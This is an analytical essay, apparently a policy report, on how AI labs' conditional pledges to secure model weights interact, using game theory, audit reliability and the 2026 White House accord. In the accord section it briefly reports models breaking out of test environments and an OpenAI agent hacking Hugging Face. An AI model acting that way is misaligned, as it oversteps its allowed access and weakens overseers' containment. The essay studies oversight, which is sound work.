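Anthropic changed more of its policy. Until February 2026, the Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whether or not other developers did the same. Version 3.0, dated February 24, replaced this commitment with the two columns described earlier, one for the company's own plans and one for the whole industry. It also stopped listing specific controls for future models, because Anthropic had found such lists too rigid. Anthropic now asks a developer to make "a strong argument" that its measures are good enough. This approach can adapt to new threats, but rivals will find an argument harder to check than a list.

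The gap between the columns matters for security well before AI can automate research. For models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need security roughly in line with SL4. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones, which it designed for a less dangerous class of model.

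An appendix to version 3.4 contains the three commitments about competitors described earlier: delaying when well ahead, matching competitors that all have strong measures, and trying to copy a single competitor's better measure. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost or that cause AI progress to speed up dramatically. In July Anthropic clarified that a steady pace of progress wouldn't count as a dramatic speedup, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Only the third commitment applies to models that could help design new weapons but fall short of this threshold, and it doesn't require any delay.

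### What happens when nobody knows

All three clauses depend on facts about rivals' security that companies mostly keep secret. Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies. The clauses differ in what a company owes while it remains ignorant:

| Company | What it has to establish | What then follows | If it can't establish this |
|---|---|---|---|
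| Google | Its security is at least as good as that of similar models | It may accept less than its recommended level | It needs the recommended level or another reason to call its security adequate |
| OpenAI | A rival has a comparably dangerous model and weaker safeguards | It may lower its own safeguards, but not to the rival's level | It keeps its safeguards as they are |
| Anthropic | Every rival with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained | It must match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary | It keeps its existing protections as a minimum |

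OpenAI must prove that a rival is careless before it can relax its security, whereas Anthropic must see that its rivals are careful before its promise to match them takes effect. If labs could not see each other's security, OpenAI's clause would keep its security where it was, and Anthropic's would never raise its security above the minimum. OpenAI's clause is therefore stricter under secrecy, although the level it preserves is vague.

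The clauses also affect how much rivals want to disclose. A careful lab that wants Anthropic to match it has reason to publish as much proof of its care as it safely can, and Anthropic says it hopes developers will invest in such demonstrations. But a careless lab that fears being undercut by OpenAI does better to hide its weaknesses, because exposing them could let OpenAI spend less too.

### Matching a rival and staying ahead of it

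OpenAI's "more protective" goes only one step further than Google's "match or exceed", but it changes which outcomes are possible. With only two choices, a lab that promises to be more protective than a rival that cuts corners has to comply, so it accepts S where a matching lab would take P. In the assurance game, a rival that believed this promise would comply too, because that is its best reply to certain compliance. But the promise is harder to believe than a promise to match, since a lab that kept it against a careless rival would get 0 instead of 2.

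Security comes in many grades, so the extra cost of exceeding a competitor's security rather than matching it can be small. Suppose the labs are at SL4 and a newcomer releases an equally dangerous model at SL2. If Google compared itself with the newcomer, it could drop to SL2. OpenAI could drop to slightly above SL2 and would have to announce it. If the newcomer later rose to SL3, Google's clause would still allow SL2 if another similar model were at that level, while OpenAI would have to rise above SL3 to keep relying on its clause against that newcomer.

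Two labs also can't both use OpenAI's clause to justify low security by citing each other, because each would have to be more protective than the other. They could still both believe they were ahead, since each knows little about the other's security, or both could cite a third lab. Neither clause lets a company fall below the least secure lab it compares itself with, so how far security can fall across all the labs depends on the least secure developer with a comparable model, which may have made no promise.

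Google and OpenAI both justify this flexibility by marginal risk, the danger that one company adds to what others already cause. To see the argument's appeal, suppose six labs have similar models, each lab has a 20% chance of losing its weights if it is careless, and the public suffers the same harm whether thieves get one copy or six. If five labs are secure, the sixth adds 20 percentage points of risk by being careless. If the other five are already careless, it adds only 0.2 × 0.8⁵, or about 6.6 points. This is consistent with Google's claim that its security recommendations are "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applies them, although 6.6 points is not negligible.

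Each of the six labs can make the same calculation and correctly conclude that it adds only 6.6 points, but together they create a 74% chance of a theft. OpenAI's first condition, that overall risk mustn't rise meaningfully, doesn't remove the problem, because OpenAI judges what is meaningful and looks only at its own change. Anthropic's policy also allows marginal arguments but makes them harder to use. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both explicitly approve the risk report. When risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on this argument, it must also report what it knows about competitors and what it has done to press for regulation.

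### Candour or a race to the bottom

Critics fear that clauses like these let the least careful developer set the standard. In the forum debate over Anthropic's change, the critic who recalled that the old policy was supposed to bind the company to the mast was objecting to the loss of protection against this. Such a commitment is useful because it holds when it becomes hard to keep, and a careless rival is one of the main things that makes it hard. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a different complaint about OpenAI's framework. It calls the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor but says it "isn't much of a commitment", because the passages on safeguards generally don't say how sure OpenAI has to be that they work. If the initial requirements are that loose, a company could weaken its safeguards without using the clause on rivals.

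OpenAI says its reason for staying more protective than the rival is to avoid a race to the bottom, and Anthropic hopes its commitments will help prevent an inadvertent one.

The case for the clauses is that they are honest. If a company would drop an unconditional promise as soon as a competitor pulled ahead, the promise misleads everyone who relies on it, while with a public condition they at least know when to worry. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its contribution is small next to that of other developers' models, and to discuss in its risk reports, where relevant, whether it meets the standards it recommends for the industry. This is close to the public admission that advocates of SL5 have asked for.

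Which side is right depends on what the company would have done under the old wording. If it would have broken an unconditional promise under pressure, making the promise conditional does little harm and gives rivals a more accurate idea of what it will do. If it would have kept the promise, the change removes a valuable guarantee. In an assurance game with two labs, if one is certain to comply, the other can comply without risk because it can count on a payoff of 4. When the first lab will comply only if the second does, the second again has to worry about what the first expects. With six labs, and a theft from any one of them hurting all, a single dependable lab matters less because the other four could still fail to comply.

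Amodei would add that a company can influence its rivals by example. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice won them over, and those companies then "become much more interested" in it. If this works as well as he thinks, it raises the payoff from complying even when a pledge has no conditional clause. But recruits can check a published policy much more easily than how well a company guards its weights, so companies may be rewarded more for promising security than for providing it. Amodei also accepts that commercial competition creates a real race to the bottom.

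### A promise that waits for everyone

Identical conditional promises don't settle who moves first. Anthropic's second commitment takes effect once all relevant competitors can show they have contained the risk. If every competitor adopted the same clause, each could wait for the others without breaking its promise.

An all-or-none commitment is meant to stop labs from waiting for one another. Each lab signs a promise to adopt, say, SL4, which takes effect only once every named lab has signed and shown that it is ready. All of them then start on the same day. If the scheme works as intended, no lab ever adopts the standard alone. A lab that signs gets R if everyone else does and P if someone refuses, while a lab that stays out gets P for certain. In the assurance game, R is 4 and P is 2, so signing yields either 4 or 2, and staying out always yields 2. The belief threshold falls from 2/3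 to zero because a lab loses nothing by signing if others refuse.

Signing a conditional promise looks equally attractive in the prisoner's dilemma, where it offers a chance of 3 with a fallback of 1. But once the promise takes effect, each lab can get 5 by quietly dropping its security while the others keep theirs. Unless the others can detect this, the conditional promise amounts to a plain one. Making the promise depend on everyone signing removes the fear of complying alone, but a lab that would cheat a compliant rival can still sign and cheat. The commitment would therefore have to lapse, or carry a penalty, when a lab could no longer show that it complied.

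Requiring everyone to join also gives each lab a veto. If six labs are each 90% likely to sign, independently of each other, the chance that all six do is only 53%. If five are enough, it rises to 89%. But then a lab may hope to be the one that stays out, benefiting from its rivals' security without taking on the same burden. Under the all-or-none rule, it knows that staying out would stop the pledge from taking effect for anyone. A trigger of five also does little good if thieves can steal an equally capable model from the sixth lab.

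Labs would also have trouble showing that they are ready. A lab can prove that it runs at SL4 only by doing so, which means accepting all the expense and slower research while it waits for the others. Labs could instead build the facilities, let outsiders examine them, and put off the restrictions that slow research until everyone was ready. The SL5 task force's goal of being able to switch within six months of a decision would suit this plan well. Signing would still carry some financial risk, because a lab would lose the money it spent on preparation if the others never joined.

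Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) describes a setting where promises enforce themselves. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing. Suppose both submit a program that complies if the other is an exact copy of itself and otherwise cuts corners. Both then comply, and neither player can gain by submitting something else, because the other's program would cut corners in response. Mutual compliance is therefore an equilibrium even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Labs can similarly read each other's published policies, and could make their promises depend on whether a rival had adopted the same text. But a policy doesn't control a lab's actions the way a program controls a player's choice, so a lab could publish the text without changing its security.

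By late 2026 the leading companies were calling for joint action but had not written a promise of this kind. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman were among the AI leaders who agreed in September that development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin reports that they argued for shared rules so that cautious labs aren't left behind. An all-or-none commitment is meant to remove that same fear of being left behind. They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

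## What labs can see of each other's security

Labs that make a joint security pledge will want to know whether the others are keeping it. The usefulness of their information depends on how accurate it is, how soon it arrives and who receives it. A government may know a good deal about a lab's security while the lab's competitors, who most need to know in an assurance game, know almost nothing.

### Five things a rival might see

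| Aspect of security | How a rival could learn about it | What the rival still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The promise | Published frameworks | Whether the lab keeps it |
| Spending | Company accounts, job advertisements, building work | Whether the money bought good protection |
| Controls in place | A published description or an auditor's inspection | Whether the controls work, and what is missing |
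| Performance under attack | Results of tests by hired hackers | How the lab would fare against stronger attackers |
| Breaches | Announcements, press reports, a stolen model turning up | Thefts that nobody noticed or disclosed |

Anyone can read a lab's published promise, but it is the weakest evidence of what the lab does. Security spending is a better indication of whether a lab is complying or cutting corners, though the totals can mislead, because a lab can pay for guards and fences while hundreds of engineers keep their access to the model weights.

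An inspector can check that controls are in place, but staff may have found a way around them, or managers may keep granting exceptions. Hired hackers would find some of these failures, but their results depend on their skill. A small team with a month to work is also much weaker than the attacker the SL5 draft assumes, which has 1,000 people working for years.

A year without a publicly known breach is weak evidence that a lab is secure. Suppose that each year a careless lab has a 20% chance of having its model weights stolen and a secure lab has a 2% chance, and that a rival starts out 50% confident that a lab is secure. If every theft becomes public, a year without a reported theft should raise the rival's confidence to 55%. If only a quarter of thefts become public, it should raise it to 51%. After five such years, the rival's confidence should be 73% in the first case and 56% in the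 second.

### Why a secure lab has trouble proving it

Since publishing details of its security would help attackers, a lab could let an auditor inspect everything and publish only the conclusion, for instance that the lab meets SL3. Rivals would then have to trust the auditor.

A thief needs only one way into a lab, so an auditor has to check many. If a careless lab has left open just one of the 38 routes on RAND's list, an auditor who checks 19 of them at random has a 50% chance of missing it.

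A lab may not know whether its own weights have been stolen, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. A lab can therefore be wrong when it says in good faith that its weights have never been stolen.

These problems are worse at the higher RAND levels. An auditor can quickly check whether staff use multifactor authentication, but to judge whether a lab could hold off the most capable states, the auditor would need to know those states' methods, which are mostly secret. Labs can therefore see each other's cheap security measures much better than the expensive ones, where they are most tempted to cut corners.

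### What observation changes in each game

Suppose lab A can reliably see lab B's security, and both can still adjust their own. In the assurance game, A will match whatever it sees, so B does best by complying. Reliable observation can therefore be enough to make a pledge hold without punishment. B doesn't need to trust A's goodwill, as long as it knows A's payoffs.

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), observing the rival's security does not by itself change lab A's choice, because A cuts corners whatever it sees. Observation helps only if a lab seen cutting corners faces consequences, such as a fine, a lost contract or later retaliation by its rival.

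Allowing inspections solves the whole problem if the labs are in an assurance game, but only part of it if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where there must also be a penalty for cutting corners. People who disagree about which game the labs are in could still agree that inspection is worth having, because enforcing a penalty requires detecting violations.

### An audit that makes mistakes

Real audits are unreliable, and a lab has to decide how much a pass is worth. Suppose A is 50% confident that B complies, and that compliant labs pass 95% of the time. If labs that cut corners pass 40% of the time, then by Bayes' rule A's confidence after a pass is

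0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40) ≈ 70%.

This is above the belief threshold of 2/3, so A complies. If labs that cut corners pass 60% of the time, A's confidence rises only to 61%, and A cuts corners even though B passed. The break-even pass rate for labs that cut corners is 47.5%. An auditor who checks 19 of RAND's 38 routes misses a single open one half the time, which is slightly too often. Checking 20 is just enough.

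The starting point matters too. If A begins only 30% confident, the better of these two audits lifts it to 50%, which isn't enough.

A lab that chooses and pays its own auditor can weaken the evidence further. Suppose it can secretly hire a second auditor if it fails the first audit, and it publishes only a pass. With the better audit, a lab that cuts corners now has a 64% chance of passing at least one of the two audits, while a compliant lab almost always does. A published pass then raises A's confidence to 61% instead of 70%, so the possibility of one secret retry makes the audit useless for this purpose.

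Auditors can also fail compliant labs. With the better audit, a failed audit reduces A's confidence in B to about 8%, so one wrong result may end both labs' compliance. Two compliant labs both pass only 90% of the time, and six all pass 74% of the time. Letting labs appeal a result or repair a fault before the others react would therefore be valuable, although labs could use the delay to hide real failures.

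With six labs, each lab also needs better evidence that the others are complying. If one careless lab can spoil the result for everyone, each lab has to be about 92% confident that each of its five rivals is complying. A lab that starts at 50% confidence in a rival would reach 70% after the rival passes one audit, and the rival would have to pass three independent audits to bring that above 92%. Three auditors who use the same checklist would probably miss the same problems, so passing all three audits would raise confidence by less.

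In the prisoner's dilemma, the same audit can support a penalty. With the better audit, a lab that cuts corners fails 60% of the time and a compliant lab fails 5% of the time, so cutting corners raises the chance of failure by 55 percentage points. A lab gains 2 by cutting corners against a compliant rival, so the penalty for failing must exceed 2/0.55, or about 3.6, to deter it. With the worse audit, the difference is 35 points and the penalty must exceed about 5.7. Poor audits therefore require heavier penalties, which will sometimes fall on compliant labs by mistake.

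### Knowing that the rival knows

Even if B has passed, A may not comply if it doubts that B has seen A's result. Suppose both labs have passed, but A thinks there is only a 60% chance that B knows A did. If B doesn't know, it will probably cut corners. A's confidence that B will comply is then at most about 60%. This is below the threshold, so A cuts corners too, and the pledge may fail even though both labs are secure.

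Ariel Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) shows how severe this problem can be. In a version with two labs, A and B, suppose complying is worthwhile only if an auditor has certified both labs' equipment. The chance of this is 50%, and the auditor tells only A the result. If the equipment is certified, A's computer automatically emails B. B's computer confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Each lab sees how many messages its own computer has sent.

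1. If B receives nothing, it is about 99% sure that the auditor certified nothing, so it cuts corners.
2. If A has sent one message and received no reply, either its message or B's reply got lost. A lost message is slightly more likely, since B could reply only if the message arrived. A therefore thinks it slightly more likely than not that B heard nothing and will cut corners, so A cuts corners too.
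3. If B has sent one reply and heard nothing more, it is slightly more likely than not that its reply got lost. A would then be in the position just described and would cut corners, so B does the same.

The same reasoning applies however many messages arrive. After twenty confirmations, both labs know the equipment is certified, and each knows that the other knows, but cutting corners is still their only equilibrium choice. They lack common knowledge, which would mean that both know the equipment is certified, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

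The argument depends on the belief threshold. If the threshold were just under 1/2 instead of 2/3, A could comply after its first message, and mutual compliance would be an equilibrium again. Rubinstein also doubted that real people would refuse to cooperate after many confirmations. But the practical advice doesn't depend on such long chains of reasoning. Unlike two confidential letters, an auditor's announcement of both results to both labs in the same meeting gives them something close to common knowledge.

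### What companies disclose

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of the Biden-era commitments. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024, using evidence the companies themselves had published by then. Three indicators concern model weights: cybersecurity practices to protect them, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff can access them.

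The companies scored 17% on average for weight security, compared with 53% across all the commitments. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9% for weight security, but the companies' individual scores average about 17%.) Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia, Apple and Cohere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two indicators out of three. Only Anthropic indicated that it had an insider risk programme, while OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments and access controls.

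These scores measure only what companies disclose about their security. A zero means that the researchers found no public document that was good enough, so a company with excellent security could get a zero by publishing nothing about it. The White House commitments didn't ask companies to publish anything about how they protect weights. Some of the 16 companies hardly develop models, and Wang and colleagues think a promise about weights was a poor fit for them. The scoring also required judgment, and the two initial scorers agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores across all the commitments.

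But disclosure is what matters to a competitor deciding whether to trust a pledge. At the end of 2024, such a competitor could have learned almost nothing from most signers' own publications about whether they were protecting their weights. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness could undermine security, but note that each of the three indicators was met by at least one company. The others could probably have disclosed as much without helping thieves. For example, a company can confirm that it has an insider programme without describing how it works. Such confirmation would be modest evidence, because a careless company's programme may exist mostly on paper.

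Labs cannot safely infer from another lab's silence that its security is poor. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) explains when silence does indicate poor quality. If sellers can prove the quality of their goods at no cost, the best seller will do so, the next best will follow to avoid being taken for something worse, and so on until only the worst stay silent. Labs don't meet this condition, because proving that model weights are secure is difficult and may help attackers. A careful lab can therefore have a good reason to say nothing, and a careless lab can give the same reason for its own silence.

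Companies probably disclose more now, since nearly all the frameworks METR compared in December 2025 cover the security of model weights. But METR compiled what the companies say they do or will do, and didn't repeat the scoring by Wang and colleagues.

### The White House accord and its auditors

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which made the 2023 commitments, didn't sign. The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

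webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) goes through the terms. Each company is to set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks that these controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

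None of the four layers mentions the theft of weights. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord's mention of cybersecurity concerns risks from what models can do, and the companies are also to ensure that their models don't break into other systems. This wording followed incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached beyond their test environments. Such controls may help stop a model from copying itself out, but they don't address theft by a spy or a bribed employee.

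An auditor could therefore do everything the accord requires without looking at how a lab protects its weights. Labs with good and bad weight security would then pass equally often, so in the calculation above, a pass would leave a rival's confidence at 50%. A company can give its auditor a wider task, but it can also choose a narrow one. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

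Another weakness of the accord is that nothing in its terms gives competitors, the government or the public a right to see the audit reports, which go to a committee of the audited company's own board. The signers say the four layers will give customers and the public confidence, but outsiders can't base their confidence on findings they haven't seen. The companies did agree to meet regularly to update safety standards, and those meetings could be a good place to share audit results with every signer at once.

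The original text had no deadlines. After a meeting on December 3, the White House published several, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | Each company's commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
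| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The December deadline is for hiring the auditor, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the White House described these as commitments the companies "will aim" to meet, and that a company faces no clear penalty for missing them. The companies are also due to produce roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). The cybersecurity roadmaps could cover weight theft, and whether any do will be an early sign of how broadly the companies interpret the accord.

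Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises a problem that would remain even if the audits covered weights. The accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. An auditor might have helped design the controls under review, or might agree to exclude major risks. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the argument is sound. A competitor that doesn't know how often careless labs pass can't tell whether a pass should raise its confidence to 70% or to 61%.

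The government may learn more about a lab's security than its competitors do. In October the government's AI task force told the labs to report rogue behaviour by their models (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A similar duty to report stolen weights would help show which labs' security had failed, at least where they noticed the theft. The government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of June 2. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent by a group of advocates in September, asked the president to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process.

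Secret reviews can be useful if the government penalises labs that fail, but they do little to reassure rivals, which see neither the results nor the standard. The government could provide that reassurance by telling every lab which of the others had passed and against what standard, without publishing any details of their defences.

### Staff and outside evaluators

Lab staff know things that an auditor with a checklist may miss, and engineers move between labs, talk to journalists and work with outside evaluators. On the day of the accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before one of its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Duball says in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the newspaper had seen company emails. Those concerns were about keeping a model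 contained during tests, but staff could expose weak protection of model weights in the same way.

Outsiders can infer more from the staff's silence when the staff can speak freely. Suppose 20 employees know that their lab is cutting corners, and each independently has a 5% chance of telling someone outside. The chance that at least one does is 64%. If fear of dismissal halves each person's chance, the overall chance drops to 40%. Suppose also that 5% of compliant labs face a false accusation. A rival that starts out 50% confident that the lab is complying should become 73% confident if the less fearful staff stay silent, but only 61% confident if the more fearful staff do. A lab that frightens its employees therefore makes its own pledge less believable, even if it is complying.

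This concern has arisen in practice at OpenAI, which announced on October 9, 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gave both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, which also evaluates models for developers, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement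 about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. OpenAI could have a legitimate reason to be strict, since RAND counts a company's insiders among the people who might steal its weights, and loose handling of sensitive information is itself a security weakness. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, the researchers' worry about other employees could be justified, because employees who don't know what they're allowed to share may decide to tell an evaluator only what is already public.

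Clear written rules would reduce this conflict. A lab could list what staff may tell a named evaluator, including whether the lab is meeting its security pledge, while forbidding them to share technical details of its defences. It could then punish leaks of those details without discouraging staff from reporting a broken pledge.

### When more information raises the danger

Some models of AI races suggest that rivals should know less about each other. The best known is in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1 and gives up that much of its capability. The team with the most capability left wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is one minus the winner's safety level, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of disaster.

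Take two teams that care only about winning safely themselves, and suppose chance sets each team's capability anywhere between zero and some maximum. The model then gives these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Maximum capability of 1 | Maximum capability of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 33% |
| Both teams' | 67% | 42% |

When both teams' capabilities are public, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, and it cuts them almost to nothing if its rival is close behind. A team that doesn't know its rival's capability has to weigh the chance of winning against the chance of disaster, and it usually keeps some precautions.

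Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the risk, but in these two examples most of the increase comes from teams learning about their own capability, which real labs already know a lot about. Learning about the rival as well adds no risk in one example and about 8 percentage points in the other.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2023) reach a more mixed conclusion in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, better performance makes victory more likely but doesn't always guarantee it. When teams learn each other's capabilities, both take more risks if they are close, but the leader can be more careful if it is far ahead. Making capabilities public is usually safer in the model than leaving each team to know only its own. The exception is a race in which even a small lead nearly decides the winner, as in the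 model of Armstrong and colleagues.

Both papers are about labs knowing how capable their rivals are, but knowing how secure they are has a different effect. A lab that learns a rival is close behind becomes more eager to save time, perhaps by neglecting security. If it learns that the rival is protecting its weights, it has one less reason to neglect its own security, at least in an assurance game. A lab could therefore reasonably support security audits while wanting to keep its research progress secret.

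The two kinds of information are hard to separate completely. Google's framework recommends a higher RAND level as models become more capable, so a rival that saw Google move from SL3 to SL4 might infer that Google could now automate AI research. Labs could avoid revealing this by adopting the higher level early, or by all adopting it on the same date.

Information about security can also do harm on its own when labs already trust each other. Suppose each lab has an 80% chance of being sincere, with the payoffs of an assurance game, and a 20% chance of being tempted, with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. If neither knows the other's type, sincere labs comply because 80% is above the threshold, and an average of 1.6 of the two labs are secure. If each learns the other's type before choosing, a sincere lab complies only when the other is also sincere, and the average falls to 1.28. Sincere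 labs are better off because tempted labs can no longer exploit them, but the public has fewer secure labs.

With a 50% chance of sincerity, information instead raises the average number of labs that comply from 0 to 0.5. Most labs now have little evidence of each other's security, so the distrustful case seems more realistic, and in that case better information would help.

A public ranking of labs by security would show thieves which lab to target first, so it is safer to share results only with other labs and perhaps governments. But a ranking would also put pressure on the lowest-ranked lab to improve, particularly if customers or regulators could see it.

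## What repetition does to a pledge

Labs make security decisions repeatedly, so a lab that catches a rival breaking its pledge this year can respond next year. The prospect of that response can make a lab keep a pledge it would break if it chose only once. How well this works depends on how much the lab cares about later payoffs and how soon its rivals find out about a violation.

### Comply until a rival cheats

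Each round lasts a quarter of a year. The discount factor δ is the weight a lab puts on next quarter's payoff relative to this quarter's. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes next quarter and 0.81 the quarter after. A payoff of 1 in every quarter from now on is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10. If δ reflected only the interest a lab could earn, 0.9 would mean a rate of about 11% a quarter, so this lab is fairly impatient.

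A lab that follows the grim strategy complies until it catches its rival cutting corners, and then cuts corners for ever. Suppose B follows this strategy and learns at the end of each quarter what A did. The payoffs in each quarter are those of the prisoner's dilemma used earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0). A can expect:

- R/(1 − δ) = 30, if it always complies
- T + δP/(1 − δ) = 5 + 9 = 14, if it cuts corners from now on

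Complying is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 0.5.

T − R is what a lab gains by cheating while its rival still complies, and T − P is how far the cheater's payoff falls once the rival responds. If both labs follow the grim strategy and δ is at least 0.5, neither gains overall by cheating, even though cheating would be the better choice in any single quarter.

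A lab must also be willing to carry out the threat. B would be, because once it expects A to cut corners forever, its best reply is to do the same. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a university handout, points out a gap in the strategy as usually described. A lab that cheated once would go back to complying just as its rival began to punish it, and would get 0 that quarter instead of 1. The handout closes the gap by having both labs stop complying after either one lapses.

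### What the folk theorem promises

The grim strategy is an example of a more general result, the folk theorem. For any pair of average payoffs that two labs could reach by mixing the four outcomes over time, and that gives each lab more than P, the repeated game has an equilibrium with those averages if both labs are patient enough.

Mutual compliance, which gives each lab 3, meets this condition. So does an arrangement in which B always complies and A cuts corners every fourth quarter, which gives A about 3.5 on average and B about 2.25. B might accept this because refusing would leave it with 1. The theorem therefore shows that patient labs can keep a pledge, but it doesn't guarantee that they will, or that they will comply equally.

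Mutual corner-cutting in every quarter also remains an equilibrium, however patient the labs are, because a lab that expects its rival to cut corners whatever happens gains nothing by complying. Economic models of firms that keep prices high without an explicit agreement have multiple equilibria too. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) acknowledge in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, that theory doesn't predict which one an industry will reach.

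### A prisoner's dilemma that becomes an assurance game

Suppose each lab chooses one of two strategies at the start, "grim" or "always cut corners". Again δ is 0.9 and each lab finds out about the other after one quarter. Multiplying each total by 1 − δ turns it into an average per quarter, which makes it comparable with the payoffs of a single round:

- Both play grim: R = 3
- Always cutting corners against grim: (1 − δ)T + δP = 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4
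- Both always cut corners: P = 1
- Grim against always cutting corners: (1 − δ)S + δP = 0 + 0.9 = 0.9

| | B plays grim | B always cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A plays grim | 3, 3 | 0.9, 1.4 |
| A always cuts corners | 1.4, 0.9 | 1, 1 |

This is an assurance game, since 3 > 1.4 > 1 > 0.9. Its belief threshold is

b* = (1 − 0.9) / ((3 − 1.4) + (1 − 0.9)) = 0.1/1.7 ≈ 6%.

The threshold is so low because a lab that trusts the wrong rival loses 1 in the first quarter and then protects itself, while a lab that trusts the right one gains 16 in total. With six labs, if one cheat would spoil the result for everyone and the rivals chose independently, each of the five rivals would need to be about 57% likely to play grim to meet the threshold.

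Both readings of the labs' situation can be right, because labs may face a prisoner's dilemma each quarter and an assurance game over several years. If the quarterly payoffs are already those of the assurance game used earlier, repetition still helps by lowering the threshold from 67% to about 10%.

The table leaves out some possible rivals, such as one that complies for two years and then stops just before an important release. It also assumes that a lab learns the truth about its rival within three months.

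### When cheating stays hidden

Now suppose that a lab can cut corners for m quarters before its rival finds out. It gets T for m quarters and P from then on. Its total payoff is

T(1 − δ^m)/(1 − δ) + δ^m P/(1 − δ),

compared with R/(1 − δ) for complying. Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that complying is at least as good when

R ≥ (1 − δ^m)T + δ^m P,

which rearranges to

δ^m ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The right-hand side is still 0.5. With δ = 0.9, δ⁶ is 0.531 and δ⁷ is 0.478, so the pledge can survive a lag of six quarters but not seven. The belief threshold rises well before that, because a trusting lab now gets S for m quarters before it can respond:

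| Lag in quarters | Always cutting corners against grim | Grim against always cutting corners | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 6% |
| 2 | 1.76 | 0.81 | 13% |
| 4 | 2.38 | 0.66 | 36% |
| 6 | 2.87 | 0.53 | 79% |
| 7 | 3.09 | 0.48 | None: a prisoner's dilemma |

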